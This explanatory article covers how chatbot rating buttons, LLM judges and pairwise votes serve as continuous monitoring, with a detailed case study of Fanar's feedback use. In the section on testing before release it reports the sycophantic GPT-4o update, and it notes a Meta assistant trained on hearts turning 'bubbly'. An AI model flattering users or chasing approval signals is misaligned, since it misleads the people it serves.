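# User ratings as continuous monitoring of deployed chatbots

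## What the rating buttons in a chatbot record

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each answer. When a user clicks one, the company that runs the chatbot keeps the rating together with the conversation around it. Over weeks and millions of answers, the ratings let the company track how its model does in ordinary use. Fanar, an Arabic chatbot from Qatar, gave users three buttons (like, dislike and a top grade, "great"), and the technical report *Fanar* (2025) credits them with enabling "continuous monitoring" of the model.

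Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint study with eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found feedback controls in 32. Most used a binary vote, often with a list of categories and a comment box. Almost all of the controls asked for negative feedback, while requests for positive feedback were rarer or less detailed. The sample included only free products in English, mostly from large companies, so the share of products with feedback controls may well be lower elsewhere. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, document that ChatGPT already had thumbs, a text box and checkboxes in May 2023. Users who requested a second attempt also saw a question about whether the new answer was better, worse or the same.

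### The path of one rating

Users of Google's chatbot Gemini can rate an answer by clicking "Good response" or "Bad response" below it, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. They can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", type a comment and submit, but everything after the first click is optional. A reason picked after a negative rating is called a dislike reason, and it is often the only clue to what went wrong.

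The software has to link each click to the answer being rated. Microsoft's *Collect user feedback*, a guide for developers, shows one way to do this with a logging tool called MLflow. MLflow gives each exchange an identifier, which the server sends to the user's device with the answer. When the user clicks a rating button, the device sends back the identifier and the rating, and the server attaches the rating to the stored exchange. If the answer appears word by word, the identifier arrives only at the end, and the buttons stay off until then. A user who gives up halfway through a long, bad answer therefore can't rate it.

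The stored record includes more than the rating. For AI Studio, a Google site where developers try out models, Google's *Feedback* policy lists the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the rating, the chosen categories, the comments, the model that answered and its settings. If the user chose between two answers, Google keeps both, since a vote for one means little without the other. MLflow's record can also include the time. Analysts need the time and the model version to check whether a rise in dislikes followed an update. They will also want the language, which they can usually recover from the text if nobody logged it, because a fault that appears only in Arabic can go unnoticed when most conversations are in English.

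Users may not realise how much data they share when they rate a reply. When someone rates a reply from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, though it removes the link to the user's ID before using the conversation. Google uses trained staff to read feedback and keeps the reviewed feedback for up to three years. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation behind a rating even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Some people who know this probably avoid rating private conversations.

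Even a detailed record doesn't show for certain what the user meant by a rating. Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay users try a prototype, and the participants disagreed about whether a thumb rated the text they had just received or the whole feature, even when the screen showed a single item. Some who had to report something harmful skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting option in a menu, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Few dislikes for harm could therefore mean that there was little harm or that people complained elsewhere.

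Ratings are hard to interpret mainly because each one records the reaction of a user who chose to react. A rating does not establish whether the answer was correct. A user can dislike a correct answer because it was confusing, or like a wrong one because it was plausible.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Clicks, dislike reasons and comments are explicit feedback, which means judgements that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is a judgement that someone else infers from the user's behaviour or later messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use five types of implicit feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. A user may rephrase the request, object that the answer was wrong, object and supply the correction, ask for something that was missing, or praise the answer.

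The large advantage of implicit feedback is that there is much more of it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns with a thumbs up or down. A language model that judged the tone of their next messages found a positive or negative signal in about 8%. This method adds a second source of error, because the model can misjudge the tone. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own in 75% of a checked sample. Negative signals also outnumbered positive ones by roughly seven to one, but this may not reflect much about the assistant, because developers who need a better answer have to write again, while satisfied ones can stop.

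What users do, as well as what they write, can indicate whether a response succeeded. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses Asta, a research assistant whose users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of its reports. The analysis uses clicks on links in the reports as its sign of success. Clicks were more frequent than ratings and more closely associated with users returning.

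The vocabulary varies between papers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the heart emoji that users can add to answers from Meta's assistant an "implicit" signal. Under the definition above, it is explicit feedback because users add it deliberately.

### Who, or what, does the rating

An organic user is someone who uses a product for their own purposes, without having been recruited to rate it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the phrase to distinguish such people from paid crowdworkers in *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public. A tester, called an "annotator" in many papers, is someone the developer has recruited, paid or asked to use the chatbot and rate it. The two groups produce different numbers even with identical rating buttons, because testers rate as part of their task, while organic users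 rate when something prompts them to.

Testers often work in a playground, a test interface where people prompt one or more models and rate or compare the answers. Fanar's rating buttons were in a playground, and its ratings came mostly from recruited testers. Some playgrounds, such as Google's AI Studio, are open to outsiders.

The rater may also be an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. LLM judges are cheap enough to rate every answer. The Fanar team used several, including GPT-4o, to score its models during development. MLflow stores a judge's verdict in the same kind of record as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with a field that identifies the source. An analyst who forgets to filter on that field will average ratings from people and software together.

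Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a partial reason to collect user feedback even when judges can score everything. They had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, for instance by swapping a cause and its effect. Another model then tried to repair each answer, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. The complaint raised the repair rate from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for a larger one.

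In some cases, only the repair that used the complaint removed the error, so an LLM judge should always have preferred that repair. It did so in 54.6% of these cases with the larger model's answers and 80.9% with the small model's. In the rest, it chose the faulty answer or declared a tie. A judge can therefore miss faults that a model needs a user to point out. However, a model wrote these complaints out in words, and a bare thumbs-down carries far less information. The judge did even worse on real conversations, though there the automatic check of whether a repair had worked agreed only weakly with human readers.

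### Rates and their bases

Companies and researchers usually report ratings as percentages, but the same clicks can produce very different percentages. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might give 1,000,000 answers in a month and receive 12,000 likes and 8,000 dislikes, with no answer rated twice.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 20,000 ratings ÷ 1,000,000 answers | 2% |
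| Approval share | 12,000 likes ÷ 20,000 ratings | 60% |
| Dislike rate, out of all answers | 8,000 dislikes ÷ 1,000,000 answers | 0.8% |
| Dislike rate, out of rated answers | 8,000 dislikes ÷ 20,000 ratings | 40% |

Both dislike rates are correct, but neither gives the share of all users who were dissatisfied, because the 980,000 unrated answers may have been fine or terrible. A press release could still cite the 0.8% to call the chatbot a near-total success, and a critic could cite the 40% as proof of failure.

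The base also determines which changes affect the dislike rate. Suppose a redesign makes the buttons easier to see, and likes and dislikes both double. The dislike rate out of all answers rises from 0.8% to 1.6% although the model hasn't changed, while the rate out of ratings stays at 40%. Suppose instead that the mobile app drops its like button and half the likes disappear. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected had mobile versions that asked only for negative feedback. The rate out of all answers stays at 0.8%, but the rate out of ratings rises from 40% to 57%. Anyone who tracks a single rate can mistake a change in the interface for a change in the model, so it is safer to keep the raw counts of answers, likes and dislikes.

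Published figures use different bases, and sometimes different units. Meta estimated that about 0.1% of all messages receive a heart. The coding assistant's 0.6% is a share of turns, and the same clicks appeared in about 2% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 were thumbs-up. The Fanar team reported a dislike rate of about 13% for one model without stating the base.

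### What ratings add to tests before release

Before release, developers test a model on fixed sets of questions, have experts try it out and check how it responds to dangerous requests. The developers choose what these tests cover. Shuster and colleagues argued that data from paid workers follows the instructions they receive and is unlikely to match what organic users come to want. User ratings apply to responses to the prompts people write when they use the chatbot.

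Ratings also arrive continuously. Frik and colleagues point out that audits and risk assessments cost too much to run continuously, and suggest that user feedback could help companies meet monitoring duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data throughout a system's lifetime. A series of ratings can reveal a change even when its level is hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* notes that people who click Claude's thumbs buttons are self-selected, so their rates don't carry over to general traffic, but trends among them remain informative. I would add that this holds only if the buttons and the kind of people who press them stay roughly the same.

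Ratings can also help expose failures that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the tests before release had generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the rollout, and then began to withdraw the update. Only part of the credit should go to ratings, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a small trial had looked favourable before the launch.

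### Watching, choosing and training

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings serve three purposes, each with different requirements for the ratings. The first is monitoring a model, either by comparing its ratings with last month's or by reading the conversations behind a cluster of dislikes. A misleading rating does limited damage here because a person reads the conversation before anyone acts on the rating.

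Companies also use ratings to choose between models, typically through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions over the same period. Random assignment gives each version a similar mix of people, so differences in how readily people click mostly cancel out. Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's assistant this way, with at least a million prompts for each, and the version trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more than the baseline. Its tone had also become more "positive and bubbly". An A/B test can establish which version gets more hearts, but it doesn't establish whether that version is the better assistant.

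Ratings can be used to train the chatbot through a reward signal, which gives each answer a score. The chatbot writes answers, the answers are scored, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Few answers have a rating, so Han and colleagues first trained a second model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart. Its training examples were labeled 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, so an answer that annoyed its reader got the same label as a good answer whose reader never thought of pressing anything.

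## How the Fanar team used like, dislike and great

The Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar with funding from Qatar's communications ministry. The first version used two language models. Fanar Star, which the team trained from scratch, answered most prompts, while Fanar Prime, an adaptation of Google's Gemma 2, handled mathematics, reasoning and code. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected ratings during training and how it used them.

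Fanar's playground showed testers several models' answers to the same prompt. Testers could rate only one answer "great", which separated the best from others they also liked. Disliking an answer opened a menu of eight reasons. Abbas and colleagues name seven: factual errors, length, failure to follow instructions, harmful content, refusal, grammar and cultural misalignment, meaning that the answer clashes with its audience's norms.

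### The testers and their prompts

The team had between 40 and 250 testers at different stages, mostly Arabic speakers from various places. Over time a core group of 130 formed, with a range of professional and academic backgrounds, and 60 to 90 of them took part on a given day. University students also helped for varying periods. The group wrote up to 10,000 prompts a day, or about 40 each if all 250 testers were active. With so few raters, a handful of strict or lenient people could shift the totals.

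Over 90% of the prompts were in Arabic. At first, testers could ask whatever they liked, and about 70% of their unguided prompts were open-domain questions, which ask for information on any subject. Later the team increasingly steered them towards testing particular capabilities, so they came to differ from organic users in what they asked as well as in why they rated.

### Why testers disliked answers

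Fanar Star had a dislike rate of about 13%, and the vast majority of its dislikes concerned factual accuracy. Near the end of the same report, Abbas and colleagues put Fanar's dislike rate at around 15%. They don't explain the difference, which could come from a later date, a different base for the percentage or the inclusion of Fanar Prime.

The Fanar team also gives two explanations for the factual errors. In the chapter on training, the team writes that the errors "can be safely attributed" to the relatively small amount of text that Fanar Star learned from. In the closing chapter, the team takes the errors as a sign that it needs bigger models. Either or both explanations could be right, but the team reports no experiment that tests them.

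Its benchmark results give the first explanation only mixed support. On an Arabic translation of a general knowledge exam, Fanar Star answered 41% of questions correctly and Fanar Prime 59%. This gap fits the explanation, since Fanar Prime started from a Gemma model already trained on 8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while Fanar Star was trained on 3 trillion in total, counting repeats. But a similar-sized model from Jais, another Arabic and English project, scored 42% after training on only 0.48 trillion tokens, so the amount of text can't fully explain the scores.

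The mix of prompts may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose a chatbot fails on 15% of factual questions and 10% of other requests, and testers dislike every failure. If 700 of 1,000 prompts are factual questions, the chatbot gets 105 dislikes for facts and 30 for everything else. The dislike rate is 13.5%, and nearly four in five dislikes concern facts, although the chatbot is only moderately worse at them. If guided testing then cuts factual questions to 350 per 1,000 prompts, the dislike rate falls to about 12% with no change in the model.

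The team could have investigated this better using the playground, where testers saw several models' answers to the same prompts. It could have counted how often testers disliked each model's answers for factual errors, then compared models of similar size trained on different amounts of text. That would have helped separate the two explanations, but the report includes only Fanar's rate.

### What the team changed

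When testers complained about grammar or presentation, the team traced the problems to their sources and tightened its filters for training text. In response to the ratings, it also adjusted how it used other language models to write and score training examples.

During the testing period, the model sometimes answered in a different language from the user's. The team found that the model's preference training data contained unequal numbers of Arabic and English examples, and that the model was falling back on the more common language. The team corrected the problem by balancing the two languages and adding wrong-language answers as examples of what to avoid. Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether ratings or some other check first exposed the fault. None of the seven reasons they name describes it well, so a tester might have had to file it under failure to follow instructions.

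The team responded to dislikes most directly in a short final stage of training. This stage used about 9,000 carefully chosen examples, compared with millions in earlier stages, and settings that let each example change the model only slightly. It let the team retrain quickly after someone found a harmful or culturally misaligned answer. The team mixed disliked samples with examples of other skills, because a small model that learns one new behaviour can lose another. Earlier additions to the training data had already made Fanar worse at some mathematics problems.

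This final stage slightly lowered Fanar Star's scores on automated benchmarks but "noticeably reduced the user dislike rate". The team kept the stage for Fanar Star and did not apply it to Fanar Prime, because Fanar Star handled most prompts. Keeping it was reasonable if testers were noticing cultural faults that the benchmarks missed. However, the report gives no figures for the fall in dislikes, and it's unclear whether testers gave the old and new versions the same prompts. Training on one group's dislikes and then measuring the result by the same group's dislikes will also tend to exaggerate the improvement other users would see.

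### Dislikes as training data

The team also used dislikes to build preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Its training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. At the start the team had too few ratings to train a model of what its users preferred, so it used an LLM judge, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to score answers from 1 to 10.

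To make pairs from Fanar's own answers, the team took prompts whose answers testers had disliked, along with prompts from its existing data. Fanar generated new answers to each prompt at slightly different randomness settings. The Llama judge and a second judge, Google's Gemma 27B, then scored them. Each pair combined a better answer, with an average score of at least 8, and a worse one, with an average between 2 and 6. About 20% of the roughly 250,000 pairs came from Fanar's own answers.

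A tester's dislike therefore helped to choose the prompt, but the judges decided which new answer was better, so the tester's original complaint could easily go unaddressed. If a tester disliked an answer because it contained a false date, and both new answers repeated the date, the judges might still prefer one of them for its style. Fanar would then learn to imitate that style without correcting the date. The team made an exception for delicate cultural questions, where it used people's ratings to decide which answer was better.

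### Checking the judge against people

The team compared the Llama judge with human raters before relying on it for Arabic. The team selected about 700 prompts where a tester had disliked Fanar's answer and the judge had scored it below 7. Other models wrote new answers, and the judge picked the best one for each prompt. Five or six people then rated the old and the new answer without knowing which one the judge preferred.

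The team counted a like or a great as +1 and a dislike as −1, and totaled the points for each answer. It then subtracted the old answer's total from the new answer's total and treated a negative result as a disagreement with the judge. By this measure, people agreed with the judge on about 87% of prompts, which Abbas and colleagues say is in line with earlier studies of GPT-4.

This was an easy test for the judge. Both a person and the judge had already rejected each old answer, so the sample excluded every prompt on which the two had disagreed about the old answer. Each new answer had been picked as the best among answers from other models, many of them much larger than Fanar. In most pairs the new answer was probably much better than the old one, and people and judges tend to agree when one answer is plainly better.

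A worse problem is that the judge preferred the new answer in every pair, because the team built the pairs that way. A rule that always picked the new answer would also have scored 87%. The check is decent evidence that the replacements were usually no worse than the answers they replaced, which is useful to know before training on them, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can tell good Arabic answers from bad ones.

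The scoring made agreement easier still, as four hypothetical prompts with five raters each illustrate.

| Votes for the old answer | Votes for the new answer | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 like, 4 dislikes (−3) | 4 likes, 1 dislike (+3) | +6 | Agreement |
| 5 likes (+5) | 5 likes (+5) | 0 | No disagreement |
| 4 greats, 1 like (+5) | 5 likes (+5) | 0 | No disagreement |
| 3 likes, 2 dislikes (+1) | 2 likes, 3 dislikes (−1) | −2 | Disagreement |

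In the third row, four of the five raters picked the old answer as the best, yet the prompt doesn't count against the judge. The report doesn't give the number of ties, so the 87% may include prompts on which people had no preference or even preferred the old answer.

A harder test would have the judge choose between two of Fanar's own answers, as it did in practice. It would use a random sample of prompts and measure how often people agree with each other, since no judge can be expected to agree with people much more often than that.

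The team also had GPT-4o grade answers to prompts from 3,500 of the testers' chats. Fanar Star averaged 9.46 out of 10, and six of the twelve models compared scored above 9. Fanar Star's average and the 13% dislike rate could both be accurate, because a high average can hide a minority of bad answers. But a developer who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect that testers kept complaining about factual accuracy.

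### Comparing versions on 555 dialogues

When people choose their own prompts, the dislike rate can change because the prompts change, as in the example above. To compare versions, the team therefore assembled a fixed set of 555 dialogues, drawn mainly from testers' more challenging prompts. Three people compared the current model's answers with an updated model's. An updated model went into the playground for further testing only if it did better both in these comparisons and on automated benchmarks.

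The fixed set removes one source of error but has weaknesses of its own. The raters saw only the last prompt of each dialogue and the answer to it, to save time. If a user asks about marriage law in Jordan and then writes, "And in Morocco?", a rater who sees only the second question can't tell whether an answer about Moroccan food is a mistake. The set may also become less informative with repeated use, since the team chose which versions to keep partly by their results on it.

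Abbas and colleagues explain how they used people's preferences to select models, but they don't publish the results of these comparisons, so readers can't tell by how much people preferred the selected models. The caption above their main table of Arabic results mentions human evaluation, but the table contains only benchmark scores and grades from LLM judges.

### From flagged answers to a filter

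Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, started from answers that users of the live Fanar chatbot had flagged as inconsistent with Arab cultural norms. They sorted these into broad themes, such as family norms, gender roles, religious sensitivity and politics, then expanded the list to cover more topics. The result was a filter that scores each answer separately for harm and cultural fit.

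The two scores can differ. Fanar's logs include, for example, a recipe for a Caribbean cake soaked in rum, which is harmless by ordinary safety standards but unwelcome to many in a mostly Muslim audience. A filter that checks only for harm would let it through, so without the users' flags the team might not have known what to look for.

After the sorting, language models wrote more than 22,000 prompts on the topics the flags had identified and answered them, sometimes following Arab norms and sometimes Western ones. Four LLM judges scored the answers, and the filter learned from these scores. Together with existing safety data, this gave the team 468,000 prompt and answer pairs for training. Fatehkia and colleagues chose to focus on contrasts between Arab and Western norms rather than differences among Arab communities, so the filter may do worse on topics on which Arabs themselves disagree.

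The team tested the filter on about 1,000 separate questions, with people rating the answers on a five-point scale. The filter's scores differed from people's by 0.79 points on average, about the same as the 0.80 between one person and another. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.64 with each other, the filter scored 0.54 and the four LLM judges scored between 0.21 and 0.52. None of the four was the Llama judge from the earlier check, so these figures don't overturn its 87%, but they suggest that the team was right to rely on people for delicate cultural questions.

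### What changed in Fanar 2.0

By March 2026 the team had replaced its two models with a single 27-billion-parameter model adapted from Google's Gemma 3. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar 2.0* that feedback now came from users of the website, mobile app and programming interface, as well as from internal testing. This feedback and benchmark results guided the team in creating new training sets for weaknesses such as grammar correction and dialects. Each set had thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

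The team also gave dislikes a more direct role in training. In the first version, a disliked answer mainly supplied a prompt for which Fanar wrote new answers. In the second, the team paired disliked answers from the chatbot's logs with better alternatives and trained the model to avoid the disliked ones. These pairs at least contained the fault that annoyed the user. But a mistaken or malicious dislike can now train the model to avoid a good answer, unless someone checks it first. The final preference data held 280,000 pairs, including some from public datasets and some written by models. Abbas and colleagues don't report how many began with a user's dislike.

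The team also used user flags indirectly. It sorted flagged answers by theme, as it had for the filter, and used the themes to generate new prompts. Models then wrote both suitable and unsuitable answers to these prompts. A few complaints about one subject could therefore produce many training examples, including some for questions no user had yet asked.

The team also found, from the logs rather than the ratings, that the model was quoting verses of the Quran unprompted, even though they had left the verses out of its training data. A misquoted verse is a serious error for many of Fanar's users, but a user who doesn't know the verse by heart has no reason to rate the answer "dislike". The team trained the model to put markers around verses so that other software could check the wording.

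Abbas and colleagues describe moving from a manual process to a "semi-automated feedback-driven pipeline" for maintaining their models. Their detailed example is the image generator, not the text chatbot. Its pipeline starts with a tree of cultural concepts, such as landmarks and clothing. Software turns the tree into search queries, collects images and retrains the generator, and a new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on tests. Users' prompts and feedback are then meant to show where the tree needs new branches. The team had built most of this loop but was still automating parts of it, including updating the tree from feedback.

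The only approval figures in the report concern a third product, a model that answers questions about images. Testers submitted about 3,300 queries with their own pictures and could like an answer, dislike it or give no reaction. They liked 70%, disliked 25% and gave no reaction to 5%. These are averages across four types of task, with rare types counting as much as common ones. Because "no reaction" is recorded as a result, it is clear what the percentages are out of, unlike the 13% dislike rate in the first report. The two dislike rates still aren't comparable, because questions about pictures may be harder.

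There is no new dislike rate for the text chatbot. One would have been useful because the team had concluded from the first version's factual errors that it needed bigger models, and then built one three times the size of Fanar Prime. A fall in dislikes for factual errors would have been consistent with that conclusion, although the new model also differed in its starting point and training data. The team had also begun teaching the model to answer "I don't know" when it was likely to invent something. Some users will dislike that answer too, so dislikes for factual errors could fall while dislikes for refusal rise.

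## Choosing the rating controls

The rating controls a team chooses limit what it can learn. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users reject an answer, but not indicate that another model's answer was better. If users are asked to choose between two answers, they can show which is better, but have no way to report that both were useless. More detailed controls take longer to use, and organic users rarely spend much time on rating.

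### Two buttons

Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes about a second, and the user has to read only one answer. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a plan for adding thumbs to the company's AI assistant, proposes starting with these two buttons because users need a quick way to give feedback that doesn't disrupt their work.

People seem to use the quicker controls more. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. Over half of those who used the thumbs said they did so about half the times they used ChatGPT, or more often. The survey sought out people who had given feedback, so these figures are far too high for ordinary users, but the ranking of the three controls is plausible.

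The main weakness of like and dislike buttons is that a like can mean anything from adequate to brilliant. Once nearly every answer is good enough, the share of likes stops rising even if the model keeps improving.

Some interfaces have only one rating button. OpenAI's developer playground shows a thumbs-down but no thumbs-up on each answer if the user's organisation has turned feedback on. Every rated answer is then a dislike, so the dislike rate is informative only as a share of all answers.

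GitLab also planned to combine thumbs ratings with other data, such as the assistant's response time, into a "sentiment score". Worse answers or a slow server could lower this kind of score, so a team that builds one should still track the ratings separately.

### An exclusive top grade

A top grade that only one answer in each group can receive, like Fanar's "great", is most useful when likes no longer separate the models. Suppose testers give two models, A and B, the same 1,000 prompts and rate every answer. Each model gets a like or a great on 90% of prompts, but A gets a great on 15% and B on 35%. Neither gets a great on the remaining 50%.

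| Model | Great | Like | Dislike | Score if great = +1 | Score if great = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 750 | 100 | 800 | 950 |
| B | 350 | 550 | 100 | 800 | 1,150 |

Both scores count a like as +1 and a dislike as −1. The likes have hit a ceiling, and only the top grade, "great", separates the models. If a great counts the same as a like, as it did when the Fanar team checked its LLM judge, the gap between the models disappears. Counting a great as +2 gives a gap of 200 points and counting it as +5 gives a gap of 800, but the ratings provide no basis for choosing a weight. It is simpler to report the share of greats next to the approval share.

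The number of prompts also matters. A split of 350 to 150 is far too uneven to be luck. With only 40 prompts, the same percentages would give B 14 greats and A 6, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of LLM judges that rate recorded speech, found a similar ceiling. One judge gave louder versions of recordings the same average score as the originals, but preferred the louder version about 59% of the time in direct comparisons. Volume has little to do with the quality of an answer, so a control that avoids a ceiling can pick up a preference that the developer would rather ignore.

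A model's share of greats also depends on which other models testers rate alongside it. Suppose the team adds a stronger model, C, and testers rate all three on the same prompts. A and B could get fewer greats even if their answers are the same as before.

| Situation | A's greats | B's greats | C's greats | No great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 15% | 35% | – | 50% |
| C wins 40% of every group of prompts | 9% | 21% | 40% | 30% |
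| C wins mostly where B used to | 14% | 16% | 40% | 30% |

In the second row, A's share drops from 15% to 9%. Someone plotting it monthly would conclude that A had become worse. The third row could occur if C's answers resembled B's, for instance because both were long and well organised. Some testers who used to pick B would now pick C, and B would go from more than twice A's share to almost the same share. So even the gap between two unchanged models can depend on which other models testers see.

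A team can track the share of "great" ratings over time only if it keeps comparing its model with the same rival models, preferably on the same prompts. The safest rivals are open-weight models that the team runs itself, because a company can update or retire a model that it hosts. If the team's model improves enough to win nearly every time, the team needs stronger rivals. It should then test against both the old and new rivals for a while so that it can connect the two sets of results.

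The name "great" can also confuse testers, because it sounds like a judgement of one answer's quality, while the rule makes it partly a comparison. Two superb answers can't both be rated "great", and a mediocre answer might be if the other two are terrible. According to *Fanar*, the grade was for an answer that "stood out". Testers need to know whether that means the best of the answers shown or one that would impress them in any company.

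Giving the top grade, "great", takes more effort than giving a like, since a tester has to read every answer first. That is reasonable in a playground, but an ordinary chat gives only one answer, so the rule doesn't apply and "great" becomes the top of a three-point scale.

### Numeric scales

A scale from 1 to 5 lets a user show whether an answer is adequate or excellent without seeing a second answer. It takes slightly more thought than two buttons, because the user has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

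People judge answers differently, as they did when they tested Fanar's cultural filter. Suppose lenient users give a chatbot's typical answer a 5 and strict users give it a 3. If half the raters are lenient, the average is 4.0. If three quarters are lenient next month, the average rises to 4.5 with no change in the answers. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating, but only if each person rates many answers. Most organic users rate too few for this to work, unlike testers.

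Averages also don't show how the scores are spread. A chatbot that always gets a 3 has the same average as one that gets a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half, but the second probably has a serious fault. The share of answers with the lowest score is often more useful for monitoring than the average.

A scale with more grades doesn't always detect smaller differences. One judge in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* gave a recording and a copy padded with silence identical scores in about 85% of cases. When it had to choose between them, it preferred the padded copy only 7% of the time.

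### A choice between two answers

Having a user choose between two models' answers to the same prompt keeps the question, the person and the time the same for both. A difficult prompt or a strict user then affects both models and gives neither model an advantage.

A user's choice between two answers doesn't show whether either was acceptable. A model that invents one reference may win against a model that invents three. A team that looks only at wins could spend a year raising its model's win rate without fixing the model's worst fault, if the competing models have the same fault.

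Users also have to read two answers, and some resent it. *Stupid Feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complains about having to choose between two wrong ChatGPT answers, and sometimes between two identical ones. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* objects to comparing long answers in narrow columns with no comment field. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a third user reports deleting the chat whenever the choice appears. Three complaints can't establish how common these reactions are, but each would damage the data. Forced choices between equally bad answers add noise, and users who delete the chat don't vote.

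A "both bad" option solves part of the problem. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares speech generators for Indian languages, gave raters four options: model A, model B, both good and both bad. Raters submitted this overall choice before seeing six more detailed questions and couldn't change it afterwards, which kept them from revising their first impression to match their later answers.

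The extra options are useful only if analysts keep them separate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 comparisons from Arena, a public site where people compare models. The dataset scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a "both bad" vote as 0. An analyst using only the scores can't distinguish a decent answer that lost to a better one from an answer the user rejected outright.

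Users should also be able to skip a comparison. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application where users can skip only before they see either answer. If they could skip afterwards, they would probably skip the longest or most evenly matched pairs, and the remaining votes would overrepresent easy choices.

### The French government's comparison site

The French government opened compar:IA in October 2024 to teach the public about language models and collect preference data in French. The paper *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user writes any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can continue the conversation with both, react to individual messages, and vote for the model they prefer overall. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates how much energy they used. Hiding the names until then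 keeps a famous brand from influencing the vote.

By 7 February 2026, compar:IA offered 104 models and had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. That is roughly 40 votes per 100 prompts, whereas the developers who used Google's coding assistant rated about 0.6% of turns. Participants in compar:IA aren't paid and don't need an account, so the rate is probably higher because they often visit to compare models.

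The same motive can make prompts less natural. Termignon and colleagues warn that people on such sites may write short, simple prompts to test a model instead of using it for real work. Users also know that the government may publish what they write, which discourages confidential questions. Schools use the site heavily, and science and education account for about a third of prompts. The site doesn't collect users' age or profession, so analysts can't reweight the votes to match the French population.

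Reactions to individual messages can show where a conversation went wrong, and a final vote can show whether the whole conversation was useful. A user might like a model's first answer but still vote against the model at the end because it failed to follow an earlier instruction.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that offers a similar choice with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can rate single answers as they appear in some chat interfaces, or rate a whole conversation during the 24 hours before the extension uploads it. Users who rate immediately don't have to reread the conversation, while those who wait have time to find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked.

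To rank the models, the compar:IA team uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a ranking. It gives each model a strength, *s*, and estimates the probability that a user prefers A to B as

*P*(A preferred to B) = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, users should prefer A 75% of the time. The calculation accounts for each model's opponents, so being compared with stronger models doesn't automatically lower a model's strength, as it would lower its share of "great" ratings. However, the method assumes one number can describe a model on every kind of prompt. A model that is excellent at law and poor at poetry will get a strength somewhere in between, depending on how many users ask about each.

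The strengths are also purely relative. Multiplying them all by ten changes none of the predictions, and if every model on the site improved equally, the ranking would stay the same. The team also uses message reactions in its ranking, but it first has to turn them into comparisons, which probably discards much of their information about whether an answer was acceptable.

The votes also reflect how the team set up each model. At first, the team ran open-weight models without a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts), while proprietary models usually came with one. One model, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably. The team has since made its practice more consistent, but some open models may still be rated too low because of the older votes.

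### How order, length and style sway choices

Some raters favour an answer because of its position. If 55% of users pick the left-hand answer when both answers are equally good, a model that always appears on the left will seem better than its rival. Randomising the positions cancels this out over many votes. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* balanced the order of the answers because order strongly affected several of its LLM judges.

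Randomising which side of the screen each answer appears on doesn't correct for length or style. Termignon and colleagues warn that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, even when the information is about as good. Users may also favour faster answers. One check is to compare the models only on pairs of answers of similar length. If the winner's lead disappears, length probably explains much of it, although some of the extra text may have been useful.

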